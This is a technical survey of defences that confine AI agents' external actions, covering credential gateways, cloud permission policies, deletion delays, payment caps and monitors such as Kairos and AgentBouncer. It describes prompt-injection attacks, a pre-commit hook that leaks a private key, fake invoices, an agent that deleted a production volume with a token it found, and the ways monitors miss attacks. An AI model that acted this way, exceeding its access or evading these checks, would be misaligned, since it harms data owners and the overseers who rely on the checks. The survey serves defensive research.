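In credential brokering, keys stay outside the agent's environment, and the proxy or gateway adds them to approved requests. In Claw Patrol, the agent sends a placeholder such as {{github_pat}} and the gateway replaces it with the real token. Cloudflare (2026) announced a version without placeholders, in which the agent sends a plain request to GitHub and a handler outside the sandbox attaches the secret. The handler can use a different secret for each sandbox, so an operator can cut off one agent without affecting the others. Dahl adds that Claw Patrol can also produce the request signatures that Amazon's cloud requires.

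A broker must insert each secret only in requests to its intended destination. If it replaced placeholders in every request, the agent could send a placeholder to an attacker's server and the broker would insert the real secret. The broker must also keep replies from exposing the secret to the agent, because some services return the headers they received.

Brokering doesn't block other traffic by itself. An example from Vercel attaches tokens to requests for two services and allows requests to every other domain without them. This protects the tokens, but the agent can still upload files to a stranger's server or use a credential it finds elsewhere. In the version Cloudflare documents for its containers, the list of permitted hosts takes effect before any handler runs, so an operator can combine brokering with a host restriction.

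Hiding a token also doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. If a broker had attached Railway's token to every request for Railway's API, PocketOS's agent could have deleted the volume without finding the token. The broker therefore needs rules about operations as well as destinations. Finally, a gateway that holds all of a company's keys is a more valuable target than any one agent, which is a reason to keep the gateway small and to limit each key's permissions at the service itself.

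### The confused deputy

Even if every call passes through the gateway and every tool works as described, an agent can use a permitted operation for someone else's purpose. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a name Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the file because its own permission allowed the write, even though the user had no such permission.

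An agent that pays bills is in a similar position. An attacker sends the company a $45 invoice for work that nobody did. The agent reads it and calls pay with the attacker's name and the amount 45. The arguments have the right types and the amount is under $50, so the gateway adds the company's credential. Every such call complies with the policy, though the daily limit caps the damage at $200.

One remedy is to restrict where arguments can come from. A rule in AWS's Dogwood examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, so a transfer to an account number copied from an invoice would fail. Agenra's directory lookup does the same for email addresses. FORGE's more permissive policy on AgentDojo checks whether the user asked for the action.

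These rules work only if the source of the data is trustworthy. If an attacker gets into the supplier register, the lookup returns the attacker's account and the payment goes through. Shivakumar and colleagues found a subtler gap in their own policy. It required the email's body to come from Sanitize but did not restrict what Sanitize processed, so an agent could run an attacker's text through the tool and send the result to Alice. Requiring Sanitize's input to come from the private report closed the gap.

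A second remedy is for the gateway to act with the rights of the person the agent is working for. Otherwise, as AWS warns, a customer-service agent might look up one customer's data during another's session. AgentCore can take the user's identity from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. Cloudflare's file-storage example applies the same idea to sandboxes by adding the sandbox's ID to the front of every file path, so agents in different sandboxes that ask for the same file name get different files.

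Neither remedy applies to a false message sent to the right destination, such as the email to Ana about a supplier's new bank account.

### The cost of modelling every operation

For each operation, somebody has to define the arguments, write the code that builds the request, list the effects and decide the policy. The company in the running example needs four operations and a few lines of rules. An agent that answers customers or pays bills may not need many more. But Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests already involved hundreds of lines of airline and retail rules, which they had to translate into Datalog.

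Language models can help with the translation. AgentCore turns an English description into Cedar and checks the result for errors, and FORGE has a similar feature. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a translated policy may omit a requirement or add one that nobody asked for, so a person still has to check it. Shivakumar and colleagues have not studied how easily developers can write Agenra policies.

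Coding agents are the hardest case because nobody can list in advance all the commands they will need. A practical arrangement is to give the agent an unrestricted shell in a sandbox whose only network route is to the gateway, and to define named operations only for actions with external effects. The agent can then compile, test and edit freely, but it has to go through the gateway to delete a volume or publish a package.

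An operator who doesn't want to keep adding operations might offer a general one, such as call_api(method, path, body). The agent could then write arbitrary requests again, and the gateway would have to interpret them as a proxy does, although it would still keep the credentials. Deno accepted a similar compromise when it chose to parse the protocols of the systems its agents use rather than define every operation its engineers might want. Those systems include Amazon's and Google's clouds, several databases, Kubernetes, GitHub and Slack.

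## Permissions, limits and undo at the remote service

A gateway checks only the calls that reach it, so an agent with a stray token and a direct route to the internet can bypass it. A check at the remote service can't be bypassed this way, because the service's own software carries out every request. If the cloud host checks requests to delete a production volume, the check applies whether the request comes through the gateway, from curl on a developer's laptop or from a thief who copied the token.

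The service also has information that a proxy lacks, because it both receives the request and stores the state the request acts on. The cloud host can look up a volume's label and delete the volume in a single step, so the label can't change in between.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a general version of this point about computer networks. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet on every hop, but a disk may still misread the file, or a machine along the way may garble it in memory. To catch all such errors, the receiving computer has to compute a checksum of the file it stored and compare it with the original's.

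A faulty machine connecting two networks at MIT swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The networks checked packets as they travelled between machines, but not while they were inside a machine. Programmers who relied on those checks had source files for an operating system corrupted, and had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark conclude that checks along the way can improve performance but can't replace the check at the end. For an agent's requests, proxies and gateways are the checks along the way. They stop many bad requests early, and an operator needs them when the service has no suitable control of its own. The analogy with file transfer is imperfect because the people at both ends of a transfer want a correct copy, while an operator who doesn't trust the agent can rely only on the service's end, which belongs to another company.

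### Permissions by operation, resource and label

Amazon's cloud has one of the more detailed permission systems. If the company in the running example kept its volumes there, it could give the agent these two permissions:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:DescribeVolumes",
  "Resource": "*" },
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*",
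  "Condition": { "StringEquals":
    { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "staging" } } }
```

Amazon refuses anything that no statement allows, so the agent can list all volumes but delete only those labelled "staging". It can't relabel the production volume and then delete it, because changing labels is a separate operation that the policy doesn't allow. The company could instead put the staging volume's identifier in the "Resource" line and drop the condition, but then it would have to update the policy for every new volume.

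Somebody may later give the agent a broader role by mistake. To limit the damage, Amazon lets a company with many accounts set denials for all of them at once:

```
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "StringEquals":
    { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "production" } } }
```

A denial overrides any number of permissions, and this one applies even to the administrators of the individual accounts. It does not apply to the organization's management account, so no agent should have a key to that account. It also does not protect a production volume that nobody labelled. The earlier permission is safer in this respect because it does not treat an unlabelled volume as staging.

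Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses, has a control specifically for agents. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), administrators can set a ceiling on what an agent may do for a user:

permissions(agent) = permissions(user) ∩ ceiling

The agent never gets a permission that the user lacks, and the user keeps full access when working without an agent. Snowflake can apply its limits on agents only if it recognizes that an agent is active, so a script that logs in with the user's own password would presumably avoid them.

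Mail services can enforce rules too. In Microsoft's Exchange, an administrator can set a rule that rejects any message from the agent's mailbox to anyone outside the organization but allows email to colleagues.

Many services offer much coarser control. Akamai's *Delete a volume* lists "volumes:read_write" as the required permission, so a token that lets an agent change volumes also lets it delete them. Akamai cannot undo the deletion. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token covers everything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging, within one project. The page describes no token limited to particular operations.

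In the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access* (mariocodesforfun), a customer asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit the user's access. A company could therefore invite a separate user with a limited role and give the agent that user's account token. A workspace token wouldn't work because it acts as the workspace itself, and Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

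### Checking a policy with logic

Large companies have thousands of permission policies, and people make mistakes in them. Amazon checks policies with a tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits:

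permitted = (some "Allow" matches) ∧ ¬(some "Deny" matches)

The user then states a property, such as "the agent can delete only staging volumes". Zelkova uses a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to search for a request that the policy permits and the property forbids. If the solver finds one, that request is a concrete example of the mistake. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible request, which testing could not establish.

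Suppose a developer writes the agent's permission as "allow deletion unless the label is production". Let a be the operation and e the label. The policy permits a request if

a = DeleteVolume ∧ e ≠ "production".

A request violates the property if

a = DeleteVolume ∧ e ≠ "staging".

The solver has to satisfy both lines at once. One solution is e = "Production" with a capital P, since Amazon treats upper and lower case as different. Another is a volume with no label. After the developer changes the condition to e = "staging", the solver must find a label that both equals "staging" and differs from it. No such label exists, so the corrected policy has the property.

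Real policies also contain wildcards, so the solver has to reason about text patterns. The method is still practical at very large scale. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) describes its use at Amazon.

The proof covers one request at a time, so it doesn't rule out relabelling a volume in one request and deleting it in the next. The developer has to check separately that the policy doesn't allow relabelling.

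Zelkova proves what a policy permits, but not whether those permissions are wise. If a colleague moves the live database to a volume labelled "staging", the proof remains correct, but the policy may now allow actions on the live database that were meant only for staging.

### Making deletions harder or reversible

Deletion protection is a setting on a resource that makes the service refuse to delete it. For a database at Amazon, the command is:

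```
aws rds modify-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier production \
  --deletion-protection
```

When deletion protection is on, a request to delete the database fails until somebody turns the setting off. This is a good defence against an agent that picks the wrong database by mistake. An agent that tries to get around the error could turn the setting off itself, so its role should not include permission to modify the database.

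With delayed deletion, the service accepts the request but keeps the data for a while. Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab shows, the request starts a background process that calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume. Railway also emails the user a link to restore the volume.

A delay can confuse whoever requested the deletion. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a Railway customer who tried five ways to remove an unused volume. Each time Railway reported success, but the volume stayed in the list. An automated reply explained that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour window. Agents often check their work by listing what is left, so they could easily conclude that a deletion had failed and try something more drastic. A reply such as "queued for deletion", which the customer suggested,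 would help both people and agents.

The window also covers only the operation the provider applied it to. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, May 2026) describes a customer who had replaced a production volume. The answer was that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours but not one the customer had wiped.

A backup protects against more kinds of damage if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that keeps copies in "vaults", independently of the volume. According to *Snowpark Container Services job service*, Snowflake's container service takes snapshots of a volume before deleting it and removes the snapshots later.

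Railway's ordinary backups are less independent. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that after a project or volume is deleted, "only the offsite logical dumps survive". A logical dump is a file containing the whole content of the database. The guide shows how to set up a small program that makes one every day at 03:00 UTC and uploads it to a storage bucket. With these daily dumps, the company would lose at most about a day of data.

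The guide's steps create this bucket inside the same project, although the guide also mentions storage outside Railway. Outside storage is safer, because an account token could presumably delete both the bucket and the database. The upload key should also not permit deleting or overwriting old dumps, since an agent that finds the program's settings gets the key too.

An agent can also ruin data without touching the volume, for example by logging in to the database and deleting a table. Railway offers a continuous archive for this case, which can restore a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. It puts the restored copy next to the original so that a developer can compare them before switching over.

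### Spending caps and repeated payments

Money is harder to get back than a volume, so payment services mostly rely on limits. Stripe, for example, lets a company issue its own payment cards and set limits on each one. The agent's card could have these, with amounts in cents:

```
spending_limits: [
  { amount: 5000,  interval: per_authorization },
  { amount: 20000, interval: daily } ]
```

These are the gateway policy's limits of $50 per payment and $200 per day. The $20 payment goes through and the $2,000 payment fails. The daily total is counted per card, so an agent can't reset it by starting a new session, as it could with AgentCore's session-based limits.

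A cap at the service also applies when someone steals the credential. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway and took customers' keys for AI services. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the stolen keys led to about $740,000 in unauthorized AI use. A customer's own gateway could not have stopped this, because the attackers sent requests directly to the AI companies. A low spending cap on each key would have limited the bill.

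Caps don't solve the problem of the lost reply, where an agent pays a $20 bill, hears nothing and pays again. For that, the client can attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the payment it intends to make:

```
POST /v1/payments
Idempotency-Key: invoice-1042

{"payee": "Acme Hosting", "amount": 20}
```

The service records the key before it pays, then stores the result with the key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. If the original request never arrived, the service has no record of the key when the second request comes in, so it makes the payment then.

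The idempotency key has to identify the bill. An agent that generates a new random key for each attempt can pay the same bill twice, so it's better for a gateway to derive the key from the invoice number. Services also don't keep keys forever. Stripe may discard one after 24 hours, so a retry the next day could create a second payment.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark used duplicate messages as another example of the end-to-end argument. A network can discard the extra copy when it accidentally delivers a packet twice, but it can't recognize a duplicate request that the application itself created.

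Railway has no general protection of this kind. Its API documentation says that repeating a change usually leads to the same state, because most changes apply to a named resource, but it tells developers not to "assume exactly-once semantics".

### Signed payment mandates

A spending cap can't show whether the account's owner wanted a particular purchase. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) points out that existing payment rules have no category for a cardholder who is absent while software acts on their instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in late 2025, fills this gap with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. Changing a mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature.

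AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate records what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorizes the payment for that checkout. It goes to the credential provider (a company, such as a digital wallet, that holds the user's payment details) and to the card network if there is one. A mandate is "open" while it contains only the user's conditions and "closed" once it refers to a final checkout.

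| | Before the agent shops | For the final purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User is present | No mandate necessary | The user signs closed mandates |
| User is absent | The user signs open mandates with conditions | The agent signs closed mandates that must meet the conditions |

The payments company Eco describes the remaining steps for a purchase made while the user is present. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the checkout matches the one it created, then starts the payment. A checkout receipt and a payment receipt complete the record. PayPal explains that in AP2's first version, the merchant also signed the cart to guarantee that it would fulfil the order.

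Suppose the company in the example signs open mandates for payments of up to $50 to suppliers on a list. When the agent pays a listed supplier $20, the closed mandate meets the conditions. A closed mandate for $2,000 exceeds the limit, so the credential provider should refuse to issue a payment credential.

The mandates can settle several kinds of dispute. If a user denies approving a purchase, the merchant can produce the signature. If the merchant charges more than the agreed price, the closed mandate contains the correct amount. If an agent ignores its conditions, anyone can compare its closed mandate with the open one. An earlier version of the specification had an illustrative table of who would be liable in such cases. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, the table distinguished wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not, and also covered undelivered goods and stolen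 accounts.

Signatures are less useful for the last two. A mandate doesn't show whether a parcel arrived, and a thief who controls the user's device can produce a valid signature. An agent that pays a fake $45 invoice from a listed supplier also leaves a record that shows nothing wrong.

Lumar's *AP2* reports that AP2 was in early pilots as of July 28, 2026, and that the protocol went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, in April. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in October the card standards body EMVCo was still developing a way for merchants, banks and card networks to find out what a consumer had authorized an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange this information today, so most companies will have to rely on caps for now.

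### What would have saved PocketOS's database

A Railway token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Even without that restriction, Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible.

Railway's project tokens are limited by environment, contrary to Crane's claim that tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab argues that "the right scope existed" for PocketOS's token and that Railway should have made the choice clearer. The first claim is doubtful, because a project token for staging would have stopped the agent but might not have done the job for which Crane created the original token. If the token had to manage the live product's domains, it needed access to the production environment, which also contained the volume.

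The 48-hour delay is the more convincing safeguard because it doesn't require the customer to foresee anything. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so almost all of the delay would have remained. Deletion protection would have been weaker, because a token with full access to the account could probably have turned it off. A daily dump stored elsewhere would have reduced the gap in PocketOS's data from three months to a day.

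Railway's staff had dealt with the same problem eleven days before the PocketOS incident. On April 13, 2026, a customer with two volumes attached at the same place deleted the wrong one through the API. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent.

Soon after the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026) confirms the change and cites the deletion by an AI agent as the reason. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

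Changes to tokens took longer. Until November, only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators can now review and revoke all of a workspace's tokens. This change would not have let them see the token in the PocketOS case, which Abdelwahab says was an account token.

Railway also has rules that block certain actions across a whole workspace, which it calls Guardrails. When Abdelwahab wrote about the incident, Railway had two, both restricting how services could be exposed to the internet. Railway's *Guardrails* now lists a third, which blocks deployments from unapproved sources and applies even to administrators. None of the three restricts deletion, and only customers on certain larger plans can use them.

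Railway has therefore fixed what made the accident so damaging, but an agent that finds an account token can still delete a production volume, and somebody then has two days to notice and undo the deletion.

### What the service can't undo or check

The 48-hour delay works because Railway controls the only copy that matters. But once a mail service has delivered a message to bob@else.example, the copy is on another company's server, and Bob may already have read it. Deleting a public post removes the original but not the copies that readers and search engines have made.

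A provider also handles only its own part of a chain of actions. The request that Railway received from PocketOS's agent didn't show that the agent was supposed to be working in staging. The payment service in the running example receives a payee and an amount but not the invoice, so it can't detect that the invoice is fake. Each provider applies its limits separately, so an agent with a $200 daily limit at each of two payment services can spend $400 a day.

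Finally, the customer has to trust the provider's own security. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got into Railway on October 20. They exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' software and obtained a credential meant only for that work. Another internal system treated anyone with that credential as a trusted client, which let the attackers read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. They eventually decrypted secrets from up to about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

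The PocketOS token had a similar flaw, since Railway accepted it for far more operations than its owner had intended. Crane could have chosen a narrower token or kept it off the disk, but customers could not inspect or restrict the build credential. Anyone who got behind the API this way bypassed the checks that Railway applies to customers' requests.

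## Holding and judging requests before they are sent

Permissions at the cloud host can confine an agent to staging volumes, but whether it should delete vol-7c1e depends on its task. Deleting the volume is part of the job if the user asked the agent to clear out staging, but a mistake if the user asked it to fix a typo on the website, even though the request and the volume's label are identical in both cases. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every task. A monitor can instead hold the request until it has more evidence, or ask a person or a language model to judge it. The two methods work together, because a held request still has to be judged.

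### Suppressing an action and inserting it later

Schneider's monitors either let a step through or stop it. An edit automaton can also suppress an action and insert it later. Riganelli et al. (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define it by a set of actions Σ, a set of states Q, a starting state and a transition function:

δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ*

The function takes the current state and the program's next action. It returns a new state and the sequence of actions the monitor sends, which may be empty.

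Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment by the end of the session, and its agent usually pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that has to decide at the moment of payment can't enforce this. If it allows the payment, the agent may never write the entry, and if it blocks the payment, it stops ordinary work. The policy isn't a safety property, because a later step can put things right. An edit automaton can enforce it, here for one payment at a time:

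| State | Agent's action | Monitor sends | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Pay | Nothing | Holding |
| Holding | Write the entry | Payment, then entry | Idle |
| Holding | End the session | Nothing | Stopped |

An agent that does both steps gets exactly the result it intended. If it forgets the entry, the payment never leaves.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions by whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. A proxy that decrypts traffic can both suppress and insert requests until it forwards them.

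The theory assumes that the program continues after the monitor suppresses its action, but a program that sends an API request usually waits for the reply.

### How Kairos holds an action

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, present a monitor that deals with this problem for some kinds of request. Kairos, published in October, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and places itself on every channel out of it. It records whatever crosses the boundary as an event:

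e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

Here ch is the channel (files, network or the user's terminal), dir is the direction, op is the operation, obj is the outside source or target, and v is the content. The staging deletion would be (network, out, DELETE, api.cloud.example/v1/volumes/vol-7c1e, empty). A tool call and a script that the agent wrote produce the same kind of event. The events in order form a trace, and for each outgoing effect Kairos uses the whole trace so far to choose between three decisions:

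- **Refuse** if one of the operator's rules forbids the effect.
- **Release** if the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources, and any sensitive data in it may go to that destination.
- **Defer** in every other case.

A decision oracle then judges the deferred effects. It can be a person or another program, but in the experiments it was a language model. The oracle receives the user's task, the deferred effects, the origin of their values and the steps that led to them. It can't override a refusal, and Kairos treats a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal.

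To show the benefit of waiting, Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows an outside guide to set up a code repository. One step is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many legitimate guides include this step, so refusing it would break their setups. Kairos defers the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The policy refuses that request, which gives the oracle good evidence for discarding the hook.

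The way Kairos holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next:

| Effect | While Kairos holds it | If the oracle releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | The change exists only in a temporary layer, which the agent can use as if it were real | Kairos merges the layer into the real directory |
| Sending a request that returns only a report of success | The agent receives a stand-in reply and continues | Kairos sends the request |
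| Sending a request whose answer the agent needs | The agent waits | Kairos sends the request and returns the real answer |

The oracle has to decide requests of the last kind immediately. If the agent asks for a list of volumes, only the cloud host has the identifiers, and a stand-in reply with invented ones would make the agent's next steps useless. The prototype assumes that the agent needs the answer to every GET request and can do without the answer to requests that change something. This rule is approximate because GraphQL queries, which read data, are usually sent by POST. If Kairos deferred one, the agent would get a stand-in reply instead of its data.

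Later steps may depend on an effect that is on hold, so Kairos groups them with it and settles them together. The prototype can keep only one group open. It must settle that group before it holds another effect, before anything derived from a stand-in reply leaves the machine, and at the end of the task. If the oracle refuses, Kairos discards the file changes and drops the requests. It can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so it tells the agent which actions never happened.

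### What Kairos guarantees

Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which means that effects leave only through the monitor, from authorization, which means choosing the right ones to release. Kairos guarantees confinement even if the agent is completely hostile:

1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

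The argument is short. An effect becomes observable only when Kairos releases it, so everything an outsider can observe is something Kairos released.

The guarantees hold only if the monitored channels are the only ways out, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the model provider does not collude with the attacker. They do not cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

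The assumption about the provider limits Kairos's control over remote effects. It decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it, so it would not hold or judge an email sent through a connector on the provider's servers.

A monitor that released everything would also satisfy all three guarantees, so whether Kairos releases the right effects has to be measured. Its authorization also assumes that the agent doesn't disguise values to hide where they came from, because Kairos traces values by matching text, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing.

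### How well Kairos chose

The main test ran 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in tool results. GPT-4.1 was both agent and oracle. Hempel and colleagues also tested Progent, which limits tool calls with a policy that a model derives from the task, and CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted.

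| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

An undefended agent often abandons its task to follow the attacker's instructions. Kairos tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task after a refusal, which helps explain the higher completion rate under attack.

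In a strict variant, Kairos refused every request it would otherwise have deferred. Attack success stayed about the same, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, while deferral and the oracle together let the agent complete more tasks. Because the variant removed both, the test doesn't show how much deferral alone contributed. An oracle that judged every request immediately might have done nearly as well.

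The test also didn't use the virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so an adapter passed their names and arguments to Kairos, and the policy specified which tools were reversible. A deployed Kairos would receive file operations and web requests, which are harder to interpret. The figures are therefore evidence about the policy and the oracle, but not about confinement, which is supported by an argument from the design.

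Holding requests makes agents less likely to finish longer jobs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but also cut completion under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their completion rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

Hempel and colleagues also tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each attack over six rounds. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacker's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew the oracle's design could probably do better. The attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

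The checks themselves add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per web request. The oracle's calls increase token use by 17.7% in normal work and 33.6% under attack.

### AgentBouncer: judging each call as it happens

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer, from November 2026, pauses an action and decides whether to allow it before it runs. It combines two of the checks from earlier sections. On the agent's machine, seccomp passes system calls involving files, programs, processes and the network to a separate program before the kernel carries them out. That program can examine file paths, which an ordinary seccomp filter can't, but the check is reliable only if the paths don't change afterward. For the network, AgentBouncer allows connections only within the machine or to its own proxy, which intercepts TLS and reads the method, address and body of each request.

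A language model, called the arbiter, judges whether an action is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It denies unsafe actions even when they are necessary. The less necessary an action appears, the more certain the arbiter has to be that it is safe. For example, an agent that has to add a folder to the command-line search path may edit the shell's startup file, but an agent that is updating a README may not.

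A coding task produced an average of 28,167 such decisions, and the arbiter model would have needed about 25 hours per task to judge them all. A list of 60 standard permissions settled 96.69% of them, and stored decisions from earlier in the same run settled nearly all the rest, leaving the arbiter only 7.8 to judge per task.

Reusing stored decisions is riskier for remote APIs than for files, because repeating a $20 payment spends another $20, while rereading a file is harmless. The store should also compare request bodies, or approval of a $20 payment could cover a $2,000 one at the same address. An operator would do better to require a new decision for each payment or similar request.

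Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine, and malicious code in the repository.

| | No defence | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 99.41% | 10.59% |
| Coding tasks solved under attack | 74.12% | 74.71% |
| Coding tasks solved without an attack | 71.47% | 72.94% |

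AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute and raised model costs by $0.0036, or 38%. With the arbiter switched off and everything outside the standard list denied, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks.

The results also show why requests have to be judged before they are sent. AgentSentinel, an earlier system, reviews events after they happen and kills the offending program. In 24 of the attacks, it acted too late to prevent the full damage.

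Only 100 of the 340 attacks used the network, for example to download malicious code or upload stolen data. The other 240 targeted the local machine, for instance by deleting system files or killing processes. In two of the network attacks, the arbiter wrongly judged the connection to the attacker safe. All the attackers' servers were simulated, and no attack misused a legitimate service, as deleting the wrong volume would. The test therefore shows that AgentBouncer can recognize a suspicious destination, but gives little evidence of whether it would choose correctly between two operations at api.cloud.example.

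Joos and Pradel acknowledge several other limits. Most of the successful attacks were steps that didn't look harmful, such as reading a sensitive file. The arbiter can't read what a program writes to a file, and it may miss code that does damage only after the run, when a build server executes it. Attackers can influence the arbiter through the user's task or the agent's stated reasons. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent and offer no formal guarantee.

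The figures of 2.7% and 10.59% do not show that Kairos is safer than AgentBouncer, because the tests used different agent models and attacks with different goals. Kairos faced instructions planted in simulated office and banking tools, and the agent resisted about half of them even without a defence. AgentBouncer faced real commands on a real machine, and nearly all of them worked when there was no defence. Ranking the two systems would require testing both on the same attacks.

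### How carefully people review prompts

A person can replace the oracle and may know things that aren't in the trace, such as that the company has just bought Bob's firm. But recent evidence suggests that people handle frequent prompts poorly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

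Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. However, data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they think when they have something substantial to consider.

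The classifier's 89% also applies only to obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The classifier missed significantly more dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for normal use, partly because it did not check file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

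Clearer wording alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent. The prompts described each action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action individually let 40.3% of those seven through. In this group, 35.3% approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet and 32.4% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

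In another group, a model screened the actions first and correctly referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them. Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance but mostly chose "ask", then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up. No real money or data was at stake, and some of the actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved.

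Developers may review remote requests less closely than any other agent action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action. Access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools was the kind they most often approved without close review, with 36% saying they did so often. Only 21% said the same about reading secrets and other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

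Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which probably make it sound better than it is.

### What an approver needs to know

Part of the problem is that approval prompts typically show a command instead of its effect, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, someone who approves "python3 cleanup.py" may unknowingly approve the deletion of a production volume.

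The person should therefore approve the API request itself, at the proxy or gateway, with the facts that give it meaning:

```
Delete volume "customers-db" (vol-93ab)

Label at the cloud host:  production
Can be undone:            yes, for 48 hours
The agent's task:         "Remove unused staging volumes"
Source of the identifier: list fetched from the host at 14:02
```

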